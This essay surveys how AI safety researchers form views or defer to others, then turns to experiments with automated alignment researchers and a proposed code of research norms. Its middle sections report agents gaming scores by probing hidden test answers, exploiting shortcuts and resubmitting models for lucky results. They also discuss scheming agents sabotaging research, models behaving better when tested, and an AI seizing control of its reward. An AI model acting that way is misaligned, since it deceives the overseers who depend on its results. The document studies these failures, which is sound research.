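Another reader, who had advised fellows on a different programme, asked for far more. This adviser said researchers should understand every reason connecting their work to a full solution, change topic if one proves unsound, and never trust employers, mentors, colleagues or funders to do this for them. The case for different research norms depends on the same distrust. The adviser conceded that this attitude is somewhat associated with becoming a crackpot, and recommended taking small steps and talking to other people often to guard against that.

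### How much to take on trust

Three well-known accounts of how to form a view allow much more deference than that. The earliest is a talk that Buck Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, gave to Stanford students in January 2020, published as *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. He recommended writing out the whole story from one's work to its effect, putting question marks wherever the reasoning is missing, and noting any step one believes only because other people seem smart and believe it.

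His own story had five steps, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones held.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Human-level AI would transform a world like the present one | 0.95 |
| It could come within 50 years, before anything else as drastic | 0.60 |
| Thinking ahead about it can do good | 0.70 |
| Developers would use a good solution | 0.70 |
| His own research was the useful kind | 0.50 |

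The product is about 0.14, somewhat lower than his enthusiasm for the job suggested. Writing out the steps also showed him that one was weak. He could name only one case of people working on a technical problem twenty years early, quantum-resistant encryption, and he suspected they had done it because they liked the puzzle.

For the last step he relied mostly on the judgement of Nate Soares, who ran MIRI and had impressed him on subjects he felt able to assess, such as parts of physics. He had chosen MIRI over working for Paul Christiano partly because his skills suited it. He told the students he had also chosen it because he thought Soares, Yudkowsky and Christiano were all much smarter than he was, and two of the three were at MIRI. His model of the risk was unusually explicit, but he took the step closest to his daily work mostly from someone else.

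A few months later, in *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models*, Shlegeris (2020) explained why he thought this was acceptable. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, lets a user write "sorry" in place of a missing step and checks the rest as if the step were there. Shlegeris wants people to know where the "sorrys" are in their own reasoning. Someone who has written "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" can keep believing it, but now knows what kind of news should change their mind.

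Shlegeris worried about two opposite cultures. In one, people are too embarrassed to say that they don't understand the standard arguments, so nobody finds the flaws. In the other, people look down on anyone who acts on trust or takes a job that doesn't involve thinking about the complete story. He wanted researchers to think about whether their work is valuable, and was troubled by one who had never considered how the best possible outcome of a project would help with alignment. But he didn't think anyone had to have a model of everything. Richard Ngo replied that deferring to experienced members of a community fails when the whole community is wrong, and that the members won't notice the error because they share it.

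Neel Nanda, later the first author of the DeepMind essay on pragmatic interpretability, heard as a newcomer that he must form his own view of AI safety. He took this to mean that he had to work out which research was useful before he graduated, and the stress nearly drove him out of the field. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda (2022) distinguishes four reasons for having such a view. It might be more accurate than the experts' views, though he doubts this. It might help the community notice mistakes. It can keep a person motivated, which mattered most to him, and it can improve the many small decisions that make up a research project.

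That last benefit doesn't require a correct view about which research matters. Nanda imagines ten good researchers with ten incompatible views, and a newcomer with no reason to favour any of them. The newcomer should give each view a 10 per cent probability, but will get more done by picking one researcher at random and adopting that person's outlook completely. This holds as long as spending a tenth of one's effort on an agenda achieves less than a tenth of what full commitment would. He suggests spending an hour writing out the case for AI safety and attacking it, and in the long run perhaps 10 per cent of one's time on such questions. People who find this too hard or stressful can do useful work by following someone they trust.

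Nanda does think deference can go badly wrong in a group. If Alice believes a problem matters, and a second person works on it because she does, Bob may count them as two pieces of evidence and be persuaded himself. Charlie then sees three believers. To avoid this, Nanda tries to keep the views he reached by his own reasoning separate from those he holds after taking other people's views into account. He would spend no more than 5 per cent of his effort on providing this benefit to the community. One commenter thought he undervalued it, because the arguments for AI safety had become much better after more people published their own.

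Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, sometimes does what he calls a minimal-trust investigation, in which he stops trusting other people's judgement on one question and studies it until he can keep up with the experts on it. *Minimal-trust investigations* (Karnofsky, 2021) describes one about insecticide-treated bed nets, which randomised trials had shown to prevent deaths from malaria. In some of the trials, researchers had visited homes every day or every week to check that people used the nets, which charities don't do. None of the trials had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. Some of the figures that people cited as evidence that nets reduce malaria came from a model that assumed they do.

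The case for the nets held up fairly well through all this, though Karnofsky says most charitable programmes look more doubtful after such an investigation. He can't do this often, and says he still takes 99 per cent of what he believes on trust. To decide whom to trust, he studies a small part of a subject in depth, looks for people who reason well about that part, and trusts them on the rest.

A fellow could use this method by rerunning a small experiment and seeing whose reports hold up. But someone who reports experiments carefully may still be wrong about which ones matter. A useful test from Nanda is to ask whether the experts would find out if they were wrong. He defers more readily to mathematicians than to moral philosophers because mathematicians can check a proof. By the same test, fellows should defer readily on how to train a probe but much less readily on whether probes will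 make anyone safer. On the larger questions, experts don't share a single opinion that fellows could adopt. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 experts, who were more divided on many important questions than an outsider might expect.

### A worked model

The following example is invented. A fellow wants to build a tool that detects when an AI agent is secretly sabotaging the work people have given it. The project prevents harm only if such sabotage becomes a real problem (0.5), the tool catches it (0.2), developers use the tool (0.3) and nobody else would have solved the problem in time (0.4). Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The chance that all four do is

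0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.012,

or about 1 in 83. That could still be well worth a few months if the harm is large enough. The number is most useful for comparing projects, so suppose the fellow could instead work on an unrelated threat with a chance of 0.010.

The fellow has time for one short investigation, which helps only if its answer could change which project the fellow picks. Raising the smallest link by a given amount would increase the product most, but that isn't a reason to investigate it, because an investigation only shows whether the estimate was right. The table assumes that each investigation has two equally likely answers, and that the fellow switches projects whenever the other project looks better.

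| Link | Estimate | Possible answers | Value of the project | Time needed | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem arises | 0.5 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.0096 or 0.0144 | two months of reading | 0.0002 |
| The method works | 0.2 | 0.05 or 0.35 | 0.003 or 0.021 | three-week pilot | 0.0035 |
| Developers adopt it | 0.3 | 0.2 or 0.4 | 0.008 or 0.016 | a week of interviews | 0.0010 |
| Nobody else solves it | 0.4 | 0.1 or 0.7 | 0.003 or 0.021 | two days of emails | 0.0035 |

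In the last row, the fellow learns half the time that other groups are close to finishing and switches to the project worth 0.010. Otherwise the original project turns out to be worth 0.021. The average is 0.0155, which is 0.0035 better than going ahead without asking. A pilot study gains just as much but takes three weeks, so the fellow should send the emails first.

Here, a fellow would gain almost nothing from spending two months reading about whether the danger is real. A much less certain fellow, who thought the answer might be 0.05 or 0.95, would gain 0.0044 from that investigation, more than from any other. But if both projects addressed the same threat, even a decisive answer wouldn't help the fellow choose between them, because it would change the value of both in the same proportion. Writing a threat model from scratch is therefore more useful for deciding whether to work on a threat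 than for choosing a project afterward.

The product of these probabilities is easy to get wrong. The fellow may have left out a step, such as whether developers act on the tool's warnings or just switch it off. Two missing steps with a probability of 0.5 each would cut 0.012 to 0.003. Leaving out other ways the work could help makes the estimate too low. A researcher who replied to Shlegeris's talk said that research also trains people and gives the field credibility, so the last three of the five steps weren't essential to that researcher's reasons for doing the work. The product also can't account for harm the project might do, such as teaching agents to hide sabotage better, because it can never be negative. It also depends on how many steps the fellow lists. Shlegeris capped his probabilities at 95 per cent, and ten practically certain steps at that cap multiply to only 60 per cent.

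Links can also depend on one another. Developers might be much keener to use the tool once agents had been caught sabotaging real work. If the chance of adoption in that case is 0.6, a fellow who writes down a general figure of 0.3 halves the project's estimated value. Or suppose the tool would work only if sabotage is fairly easy to detect. Other groups would then probably detect it too, and the probability of the last link might be 0.1 instead of 0.4. Shlegeris told his audience that he got confused every time about whether each step should assume the previous ones.

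Deference causes a similar mistake. A commenter on *Ingroup deference* imagines someone who thinks their new plan has a 90 per cent chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10 per cent chance of earning $100. Someone who trusts both views equally might average the chances and the payoffs separately and get a 50 per cent chance of $550, which is worth $275. This is wrong because the high chance and the high payoff belong to the same view. The plan is worth $900 if that view is right and $10 if the experts are, so its average value is $455.

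For these reasons, the list of links in the chain is more trustworthy than the final number. For most questions outside mathematics, Shlegeris prefers weighing many separate arguments to relying on one long calculation. A fellow can do the same and still use the chain to find the step they could check with a few emails.

### Dividing the work

If forming a model takes years, a field might do better to let some people specialise in it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's 1990 work on the division of cognitive labour explains how a community can benefit when its members don't all follow the best available judgement. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods. Method A succeeds with probability 0.6*n*/(*n* + 1) if *n* people work on it, and method B with probability 0.3*m*/(*m* + 1) if *m* people do. In these invented formulas, each extra person adds less than the one before, as Kitcher's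 argument requires.

Method A is more likely to succeed than method B when the same number of people work on each. If each of ten researchers chooses the better method, they all work on A, and their chance of success is about 0.55. If three work on B instead, and the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one method works rises to 0.63, the highest for any division of the ten.

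Kitcher pointed out that ambition can spread researchers across methods without any planning. Suppose each method that works brings a prize, and everyone who worked on it is equally likely to win. With all ten researchers on A, each has about a 5 per cent chance of a prize, and anyone who moves to B alone has a 15 per cent chance. People keep moving until seven are on A and three are on B, when everyone has a 7.5 per cent chance. The three on B don't have to believe that B is the better method, and none of the ten has to know why the problem matters.

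But nobody can award the prize until they see which method worked. In AI safety, funders and employers usually have to pay people long before that, and they can more easily reward a finished paper than a reduction in risk. Ambitious people will then favour whichever method produces papers fastest. So the people who set research agendas and hand out money do need explicit models of the risk, even if Ngo is right that demanding a theory of change from everyone drives out curious researchers. Other researchers can reasonably choose an agenda that suits them. Nanda wants basically every AI safety researcher with an idea for an agenda to have the funding and help to carry it out well, even if he thinks the idea is bad. He sees deferring to one of these researchers as a good way to provide that help.

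A comment on *Dangers of deference* makes roughly the same distinction. It advises people who hope to make progress at the frontier to be especially wary of deferring on the topic they intend to specialise in, because they could otherwise miss a flaw that everyone else has accepted. This is hard for a fellowship to apply, because nobody knows in the first week which fellows will go on to work at the frontier.

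### When sharing less helps

In Kitcher's example, everyone knows each method's chance of success. Kevin Zollman's *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007) examines what happens when researchers have to learn those chances from one another's results. In its model, doctors choose between an old drug that works half the time and a new one that works 50.1 per cent of the time. They know the old drug's success rate, but know only that the new one's is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and prescribes it if that belief is above 0.5. After every batch of patients, the doctors revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

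Zollman compared groups of three to ten doctors in which everyone saw everyone's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor saw only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups agreed sooner, but the rings more often agreed on the better drug. The new drug is better, but by so little that it will cure fewer than 500 patients in a batch of 1,000 about 46 per cent of the time. In a fully connected group, a run of such batches discourages everybody at once. If they all go back to the old drug, nobody learns anything more about the new one, and the mistake becomes permanent. In a ring, somebody is more likely to still be prescribing the new drug when its results improve.

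*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested how far this depends on the numbers by varying the new drug's success rate from 50.1 to 70 per cent, the batch from 1 patient to 6,000, and the group from 4 people to 100, with at least 10,000 runs for each setting. The ring had a notable advantage only when the group was small, the batches were small and the drugs were nearly equal. Otherwise it learned more slowly. This makes sense because large batches are rarely misleading. If a new drug works 55 per cent of the time, fewer than one in a thousand batches of 1,000 patients will show it curing less than half of them. Rosenstock and colleagues add that a community with a hard question can improve its chances in ways other than talking less, and their results suggest that collecting more data is one of them.

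The more general finding is that a community benefits from keeping several options open for a while. Zollman later showed that stubbornness, like poor communication, can achieve this. But together they may stop a group from ever giving up on a bad idea. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that mechanisms that preserve diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. In a handbook chapter reviewing the subject, Zollman (2025) calls the relationship between networks and belief "quite complex".

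AI safety resembles the case in which the effect appears, since few people work on each question and the evidence is noisy. But the resemblance is limited, because the doctors eventually see whether their patients recover, and they share only results, not opinions. Nanda's chain of Alice, Bob and Charlie is a different problem. Charlie counts the same judgement three times, and would do better knowing more about where Bob's opinion came from. Alignment researchers could share all their data and reasons and still pursue several approaches, provided that funders don't all back the same one.

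The simulations also don't show that each researcher needs their own model of the risk. A loyal follower of an unpopular school of thought keeps it alive just as well as someone who reasoned their way into it. The damage comes from a whole cohort of fellows deferring to the same few people.

### What employers ask for

Employers have mostly wanted people who can carry out someone else's agenda. MATS sorts researchers into Connectors, who define new agendas and often found organisations; Iterators, who develop an agenda through experiments; and Amplifiers, who help research teams grow. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (Yams, Jones et al., 2024) draws on 31 interviews MATS did with senior people in the field. It found that small safety organisations and the safety teams at large AI companies most wanted Iterators, while organisations with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers.

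In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical teams still preferred Iterators, but most interviewees expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems took over more experimental work. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, also describes demand for Iterators as starting to change, partly because AI coding agents make engineering easier.

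The people MATS interviewed had too few senior staff to supervise juniors, so they looked for newcomers who needed little supervision. They considered research taste, the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance, the most essential skill and the hardest to find. Some said that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. They also wanted training to cover which threat models are plausible, which agendas address them and what each agenda assumes.

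This is a synthesis of impressions from 23 conversations, and MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. Employers also know which skills are hard to hire for, but these may not be the skills that would reduce the risk. Still, their forecast weakens the case for letting most researchers defer, which depends on there being plenty of useful work in carrying out other people's agendas. AI systems are taking over a growing share of that work.

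## Automated alignment research and work that can be checked

An AI agent can work on a research problem without being told why it matters. Someone gives it a task and a way to score answers, and it runs experiments until the score stops rising. AI companies hope to hand much of alignment research to such agents, because AI systems are helping to build their successors and human researchers may not keep up. The attempt is a good test of how much alignment research people can delegate to a researcher who doesn't know the reasons for it.

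### Judging the work and judging the worker

In April 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what might stop people from getting expert-level alignment research out of AI systems capable of producing it. He was especially interested in evaluation. If people can tell when an agent has done a task well, they can train it on their verdicts, or at least keep adjusting it until it improves. Otherwise, the agent may cheat, for instance by bypassing the tests its code is supposed to pass. It may be sycophantic and produce a research plan that flatters its users' mistaken views. Or the users may be clueless and have no idea what to think of the result.

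Carlsmith distinguishes between output-focused and process-focused evaluation of research. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check the book itself, which is output-focused, or ask who wrote it and how, which is process-focused. He notes that most real judgements mix the two. Researchers who read a colleague's paper usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do good work. They have less such evidence about an AI system, so they have to check its output more carefully.

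Other AI systems can help people check the output, by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones or by debating each other. Carlsmith doesn't know how much this will help. A large team of average online workers probably couldn't assess new work in string theory, however finely the task was divided.

Researchers can learn about the process by studying how an agent's behaviour carries over from tasks they can mark to tasks they can't. Suppose they can mark physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not level 3. They train the agent on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some evidence of how it will do on level 3. One commenter pointed out that an agent that had only learned to impress its markers would also do well on the first two levels.

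Some kinds of research are harder to evaluate than others, and Carlsmith places them on a spectrum. At one end is work that aims to improve a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. Next is what he calls normal science, using the term more loosely than Kuhn did, where people have to interpret results but can run another experiment when they disagree. He thinks people have a good record of judging such work, thanks to experiments and formal methods like mathematical proof. At the other end is conceptual research, where people can only think and argue, and have often disagreed for a very long time. Much alignment research is empirical, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it. He hopes that automated empirical researchers could then test ways of evaluating conceptual research.

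This plan gets much riskier if the agents are scheming (deliberately seeking power for themselves), because they might sabotage the research or hold back their best work. Carlsmith would first look for another plan. If people had to use such agents anyway, he would trust them more with work that people can check through experiments or proofs.

### Whether checkable work is enough

One commenter objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters after nerve cells release them, and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both. The commenter thought that one of the experiments didn't measure what its authors believed it did, and that nobody would discover this without questioning an assumption the authors hadn't noticed making.

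Carlsmith replied that he classifies research by how people can check it, regardless of the kind of thinking that produced it. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but physicists could test it with predictions and mathematics. Similarly, if someone suggests that a neurotransmitter leaves the gap between two cells well before any cell reabsorbs it, an experiment can probably show whether that is true.

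The commenter then described a case that would be harder to settle by experiment. If a researcher asks an AI system whether a paper is missing a key idea, the researcher can usually check an idea it names, but not an answer that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought this was much like asking for a better network design, where companies also have to find out whether a system is giving them its best ideas, and have strong reasons to solve the problem. The commenter roughly agreed. But a company that misses a better design loses some efficiency, while one that misses a flaw in a safety argument may release a dangerous system, so methods good enough for network design may not be good enough for alignment.

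Another commenter doubted that commercial pressure would produce good evaluation. Suppose an investor gives an AI system $100,000 and promises to press its reward button if the money later yields $1 billion and a year of checks finds nothing improper. The investor doesn't need to be good at judging business plans. The commenter thought most of the economy could run this way but alignment couldn't, because the failure that matters is the system taking control, after which nobody could withhold the reward. Carlsmith had argued in the essay that such distant rewards are slow and scarce as training signals. The commenter replied that people reached the Moon without practising on earlier Moon landings.

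In another exchange, Carlsmith accepted that research on making AI more capable may be easier to automate than alignment research. He considers slowing capabilities research extremely important even if alignment research can be automated.

Someone suggested that Carlsmith drop his categories and talk only about how easy progress is to verify, and explained why ease of verification matters to a whole field. In biology, they argued, people with good judgement often see the answer early, then gather evidence until everyone else has to accept it. Philosophers can't do this, so bad ideas survive and the people who hold them hire others who agree. Carlsmith was happy with the simpler scale but wanted to keep asking what makes some work easier to verify.

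### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians have the strongest check, since the proof-checking language Lean lets a computer verify every step of a proof. The check works the same way regardless of who or what wrote the proof, or why.

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, that the papers fall into 372 families of results, and that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. That is roughly one family for every eleven problems. This low rate does little harm in mathematics, where a failed proof wastes some computing time and a checker can reject it. An alignment team that received eleven plausible proposals, one of them sound, would still have to work out which one was sound.

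About 45 per cent of the OpenAI papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers that had none because of a sign error. The post recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it, partly because a checker only confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, which may not be the statement in the paper. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the post estimates that for about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the same paper, so the code doesn't confirm the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered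 every main result.

Someone who understands the problem therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. A checker also can't decide whether the problem was worth stating. Algebraists had decided decades earlier that Lech's conjecture was, so the model did not have to make that judgement. Alignment researchers who want to delegate work in this way have to supply both the problem and a reason to believe that solving it would help.

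### Experiments with automated alignment researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an alignment problem with a numerical score. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. As a stand-in, the team used a small language model to teach a larger one. Let *w* be the small model's accuracy, *s* the large model's accuracy after learning from the small model's labels, and *c* its accuracy after learning from correct labels. The score is

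(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student reaches 75 per cent with the teacher's labels but could reach 80 per cent with correct ones, the score is 0.75, because the student has closed 15 points of the 20-point gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each given a different vague starting direction, then worked in parallel for five days and scored 0.97. They used 800 hours of agent time in total, which cost about $18,000. The agents also had unlimited scored attempts, so they gradually came to fit their methods to the test set.

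To see whether the gains were real, the team applied two of the methods to new subjects. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code. When the team tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it gained half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to draw a strong enough signal from the model. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to develop them.

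The agents cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer, which was usually right. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some recovered hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The team disqualified the cheating it found, but some of the shortcuts on mathematics and code had also passed tests on harder or differently sourced problems. To recognize that these high scores were worthless, a researcher had to know that the goal was to learn from a weak teacher.

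Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten problems closer to those in systems people use, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Public tests already measure all ten. For each problem, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents had up to two days to find ways of retraining a small open model to reduce it. The agents saw their scores on three to five tests, combined as a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve the score on any one test scored zero overall. The team rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability, and kept one further test hidden from the agents.

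The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures. The methods the team selected also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly did well in conversations of one to five turns designed to provoke bad behaviour. When agents optimised for a single test, the improvement didn't carry over. The team also borrowed a kind of preregistration, in which an agent had to describe its method in a short paper before each training run, and the system froze the paper until the score came in. Even so, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a better score by chance.

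For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven failures they addressed, the best AI method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the AI score is the highest of about 150. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random error, the top score would on average overstate the true value by about 2.6 standard deviations of that error. The results on the hidden test and the larger models are better evidence that the methods work.

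Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. With the tests already fixed, expert guidance on improving the scores apparently added nothing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied an earlier stage, the creation of new benchmarks, and found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. That study covered AI research in general, but together the two results suggest that human judgement currently matters more for deciding what to measure than for raising the score.

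In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, which is the arrangement AI companies would need. That model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the model Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, and the team hasn't tested whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

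### Errors that nobody notices

All these experiments concern tasks where experts can verify success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls these crisp tasks. The paper's greater concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a test on a present model implies about its successor. Agents trained on that judgement will learn its errors, and the mistakes that remain will be those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model it is studying that it is being tested.

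Bowkis and colleagues are less confident than Carlsmith that empirical research is a safe place to start, because tasks that seem clear-cut involve many small judgements. An agent that searches for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up a situation and how to describe what happened. Someone then has to combine the results to estimate whether the next model is safe. Carlsmith agrees that this last step is at least partly conceptual.

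Combining results is difficult even when each one is correct. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model is scheming. Ten studies each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a scheming model and never flag a model that isn't scheming, and all ten find nothing. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 1,000. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, which would make them all miss a scheming model. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 11, and another hundred studies of the same kind would barely change it. A team of AI agents running on a single model could produce those hundred studies in a week, and all of them would share that model's blind spots.

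In physics, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but a developer that wrongly judges a model safe may release it before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect people, at least in the early stages, to set the targets, judge whether the agents are improving anything beyond the score, and decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Doing that well requires an explicit model of how the system could cause harm. They expect agents to take over more of these judgements later, and want better ways to train and check the agents before then.

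### Restating problems for outsiders

People can also delegate alignment problems to other people. If someone restates part of alignment as a problem in mathematics or computer science, specialists can solve it without accepting, or even knowing, the argument about danger from AI. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a fund announced in 2025, is meant to attract researchers from fields such as complexity theory and game theory.

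The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, published a good example in the same year. It concerns reversible circuits that turn any string of 3*n* bits into another string of 3*n* bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and a random output ends in *n* zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so about 2ⁿ inputs should have both properties. That is roughly a thousand when *n* is 10. A circuit with no such input would be an extremely unlikely coincidence unless something about its structure explained it. The centre conjectured that some efficient checker accepts a reasonably short explanation for every circuit with no such input, but accepts none for 99 per cent of random circuits.

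A complexity theorist can work on the conjecture for pleasure. The centre is asking because it hopes to find similar explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does, which might help people notice when a network starts behaving well for a different and less trustworthy reason. Proving the conjecture would not show that anyone can find such explanations for real networks. For that, the centre would still need people who understand how the circuit relates to the danger.

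The obvious objection is that restating the problem is the hard part. Christiano's attempts to get an AI system to report what it knows failed repeatedly because each precise version of the problem left out something important. The score that Wen and colleagues used is also a restatement, with a small model in place of human supervisors. Their agents nearly solved this version, but so far the solution hasn't helped with a production model. Even a complete solution wouldn't show that people supervising a much more capable system are in the same position as a small model teaching a larger one. For instance, the small model's mistakes aren't deliberate, and the larger model has no incentive to exploit them.

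I think the objection is right about where the difficulty lies, but it doesn't make delegation pointless. Once cryptographers had exact definitions of security, many people who had no secrets to protect could prove theorems about those definitions. A few people with an explicit model can create work for many people without one. But if they restate the problem wrongly, all of that work is wasted, and neither a proof checker nor a rising score would reveal the mistake. Whoever poses such a problem should therefore publish the reasons to think a solution would help, along with the result that would show it doesn't. The specialists can work without reading this document, but someone has to go back to it when a solution arrives.

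## A proposed code of research norms for AI safety

Publishing the reasons for choosing a problem lets outsiders check one part of a project. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of eight principles meant to let them check nearly all of it. Like the people who call AI safety pre-paradigmatic, Navaie thinks the field needs its own research norms. But Navaie's two main reasons would still hold if everyone in the field agreed on its foundations.

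### Norms that follow from the stakes

The first reason is that safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, which takes much more evidence than showing that it can. A few successes will usually persuade people that a system can do something, which is what most AI researchers want to show. But if a harmful behaviour occurs in one of every 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A system that recognises tests and behaves better during them could pass any number of trials.

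The other reason is that safety researchers have to limit the worst case, while most AI researchers report an average. Suppose one system loses $100 in one use out of a hundred, and another loses $1 million in one use out of a million. Both lose $1 per use on average. A test of 10,000 uses will almost certainly reveal the first system's losses but has only a 1 per cent chance of revealing the second's, so the system that can lose $1 million will probably appear to lose nothing.

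A researcher can satisfy one of these demands without the other. Someone who attacks a model a thousand times and reports the average result has looked for harmful behaviour but hasn't shown how bad the worst case could be.

Aircraft designers face both demands, and nobody calls aeronautics pre-paradigmatic. They aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie treats that figure only as an analogy, because AI developers lack the failure statistics to calculate a comparable rate and their systems keep changing. Navaie concludes from aviation that a safety claim needs stronger evidence when being wrong would cause more harm. Norms justified this way shouldn't relax as a field matures. They also apply more to claims than to people, so the code doesn't require each researcher to have an explicit model of why a problem matters. The closest it comes is asking researchers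 to state what a result does and doesn't imply for anyone who might act on it.

### The eight principles

Scorers can use a rubric to give a paper 0 for each principle that is absent, 1 for each that is partly present and 2 for each that is fully met. They may consult only the paper, its appendices and any materials it links to, and they give the lower score when in doubt.

| Principle | What researchers must do | What earns a 2 |
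|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | Preregister hypotheses, and release code, data and models before publication | Enough material for others to examine the work, or a written plan covering what stays private |
| 2. Full reporting | Report failures and null results, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest | Failures alongside successes, main outcomes chosen in advance, disclosure of any special access, and a public way to correct errors |
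| 3. Proportionate claims | Match each claim to the strength of the evidence | Clear measures and baselines, with at least one check of robustness |
| 4. Independent verification | Commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim | A replication or structured attack by outsiders, or a release designed to support one |
| 5. Care of materials | Maintain data, tests and models as shared resources | Versioned releases with a permanent identifier, a licence and someone responsible for upkeep |
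| 6. Red-teaming | Have people try to break the result, and publish what they find | A stated threat model, systematic tests, and a report of what worked and what failed |
| 7. Uncertainty | Keep an up-to-date register of what is unknown | A list of assumptions and possible failures, a statement of the remaining risk, and findings that would refute the claim |
| 8. Epistemic hygiene | Label speculation, and appoint devil's advocates | Clear limits on what the result implies, and advice for people who might act on it |

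The duties and the scores don't always match. A team could label all its speculation, appoint a devil's advocate and still score 0 in the last row because it gave decision-makers no advice. A team can also get full marks for transparency without preregistering anything.

Navaie's code lets researchers withhold some information, because some results would help people misuse AI and companies have trade secrets. It has four levels of disclosure. At L0, researchers publish everything the law allows. At L1, they publish their materials but remove dangerous details, such as the prompts that make an attack work. At L2, they share sensitive materials only with approved outsiders, who can try to replicate or break the result. At L3, they announce what they are withholding and why, and release it once the danger has fallen. A committee must approve each restriction, set a date or condition for reconsidering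 it, and record the decision publicly under its members' names. Navaie compares this to drug companies, which publish trial plans and side effects but keep their manufacturing methods secret.

### Scoring one paper

Navaie tried the rubric on eight influential papers. One was *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), in which Elhage and colleagues described a way to reverse-engineer small language models. It scored 5 out of 16, with 1 point each for transparency, proportionate claims, independent verification, care of materials and epistemic hygiene, and 0 for full reporting, red-teaming and uncertainty.

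Under the rubric, the 1 for transparency means Elhage and colleagues released some materials, or described their methods well enough for others to rebuild the work, but didn't disclose everything. The 1 for verification means they checked their own work thoroughly but documented no check by outsiders. The 0 for uncertainty means they offered no more than general remarks about limitations. They could have earned a 2 for verification by reporting a replication by another team, or by releasing a package designed for hostile testing with clear instructions for use.

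A 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues, on making image classifiers resist attack, also got 5 points. It got one for red-teaming, which was close to its subject, and 0 for care of materials. Navaie doesn't add up the scores, and this example suggests why a total would be misleading. Navaie also warns that the rubric measures visible practices, which may not reflect how good a paper is or whether it makes anyone safer.

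### How common the practices are

In a separate pilot study, Navaie read ten alignment papers and recorded whether each met five simpler criteria.

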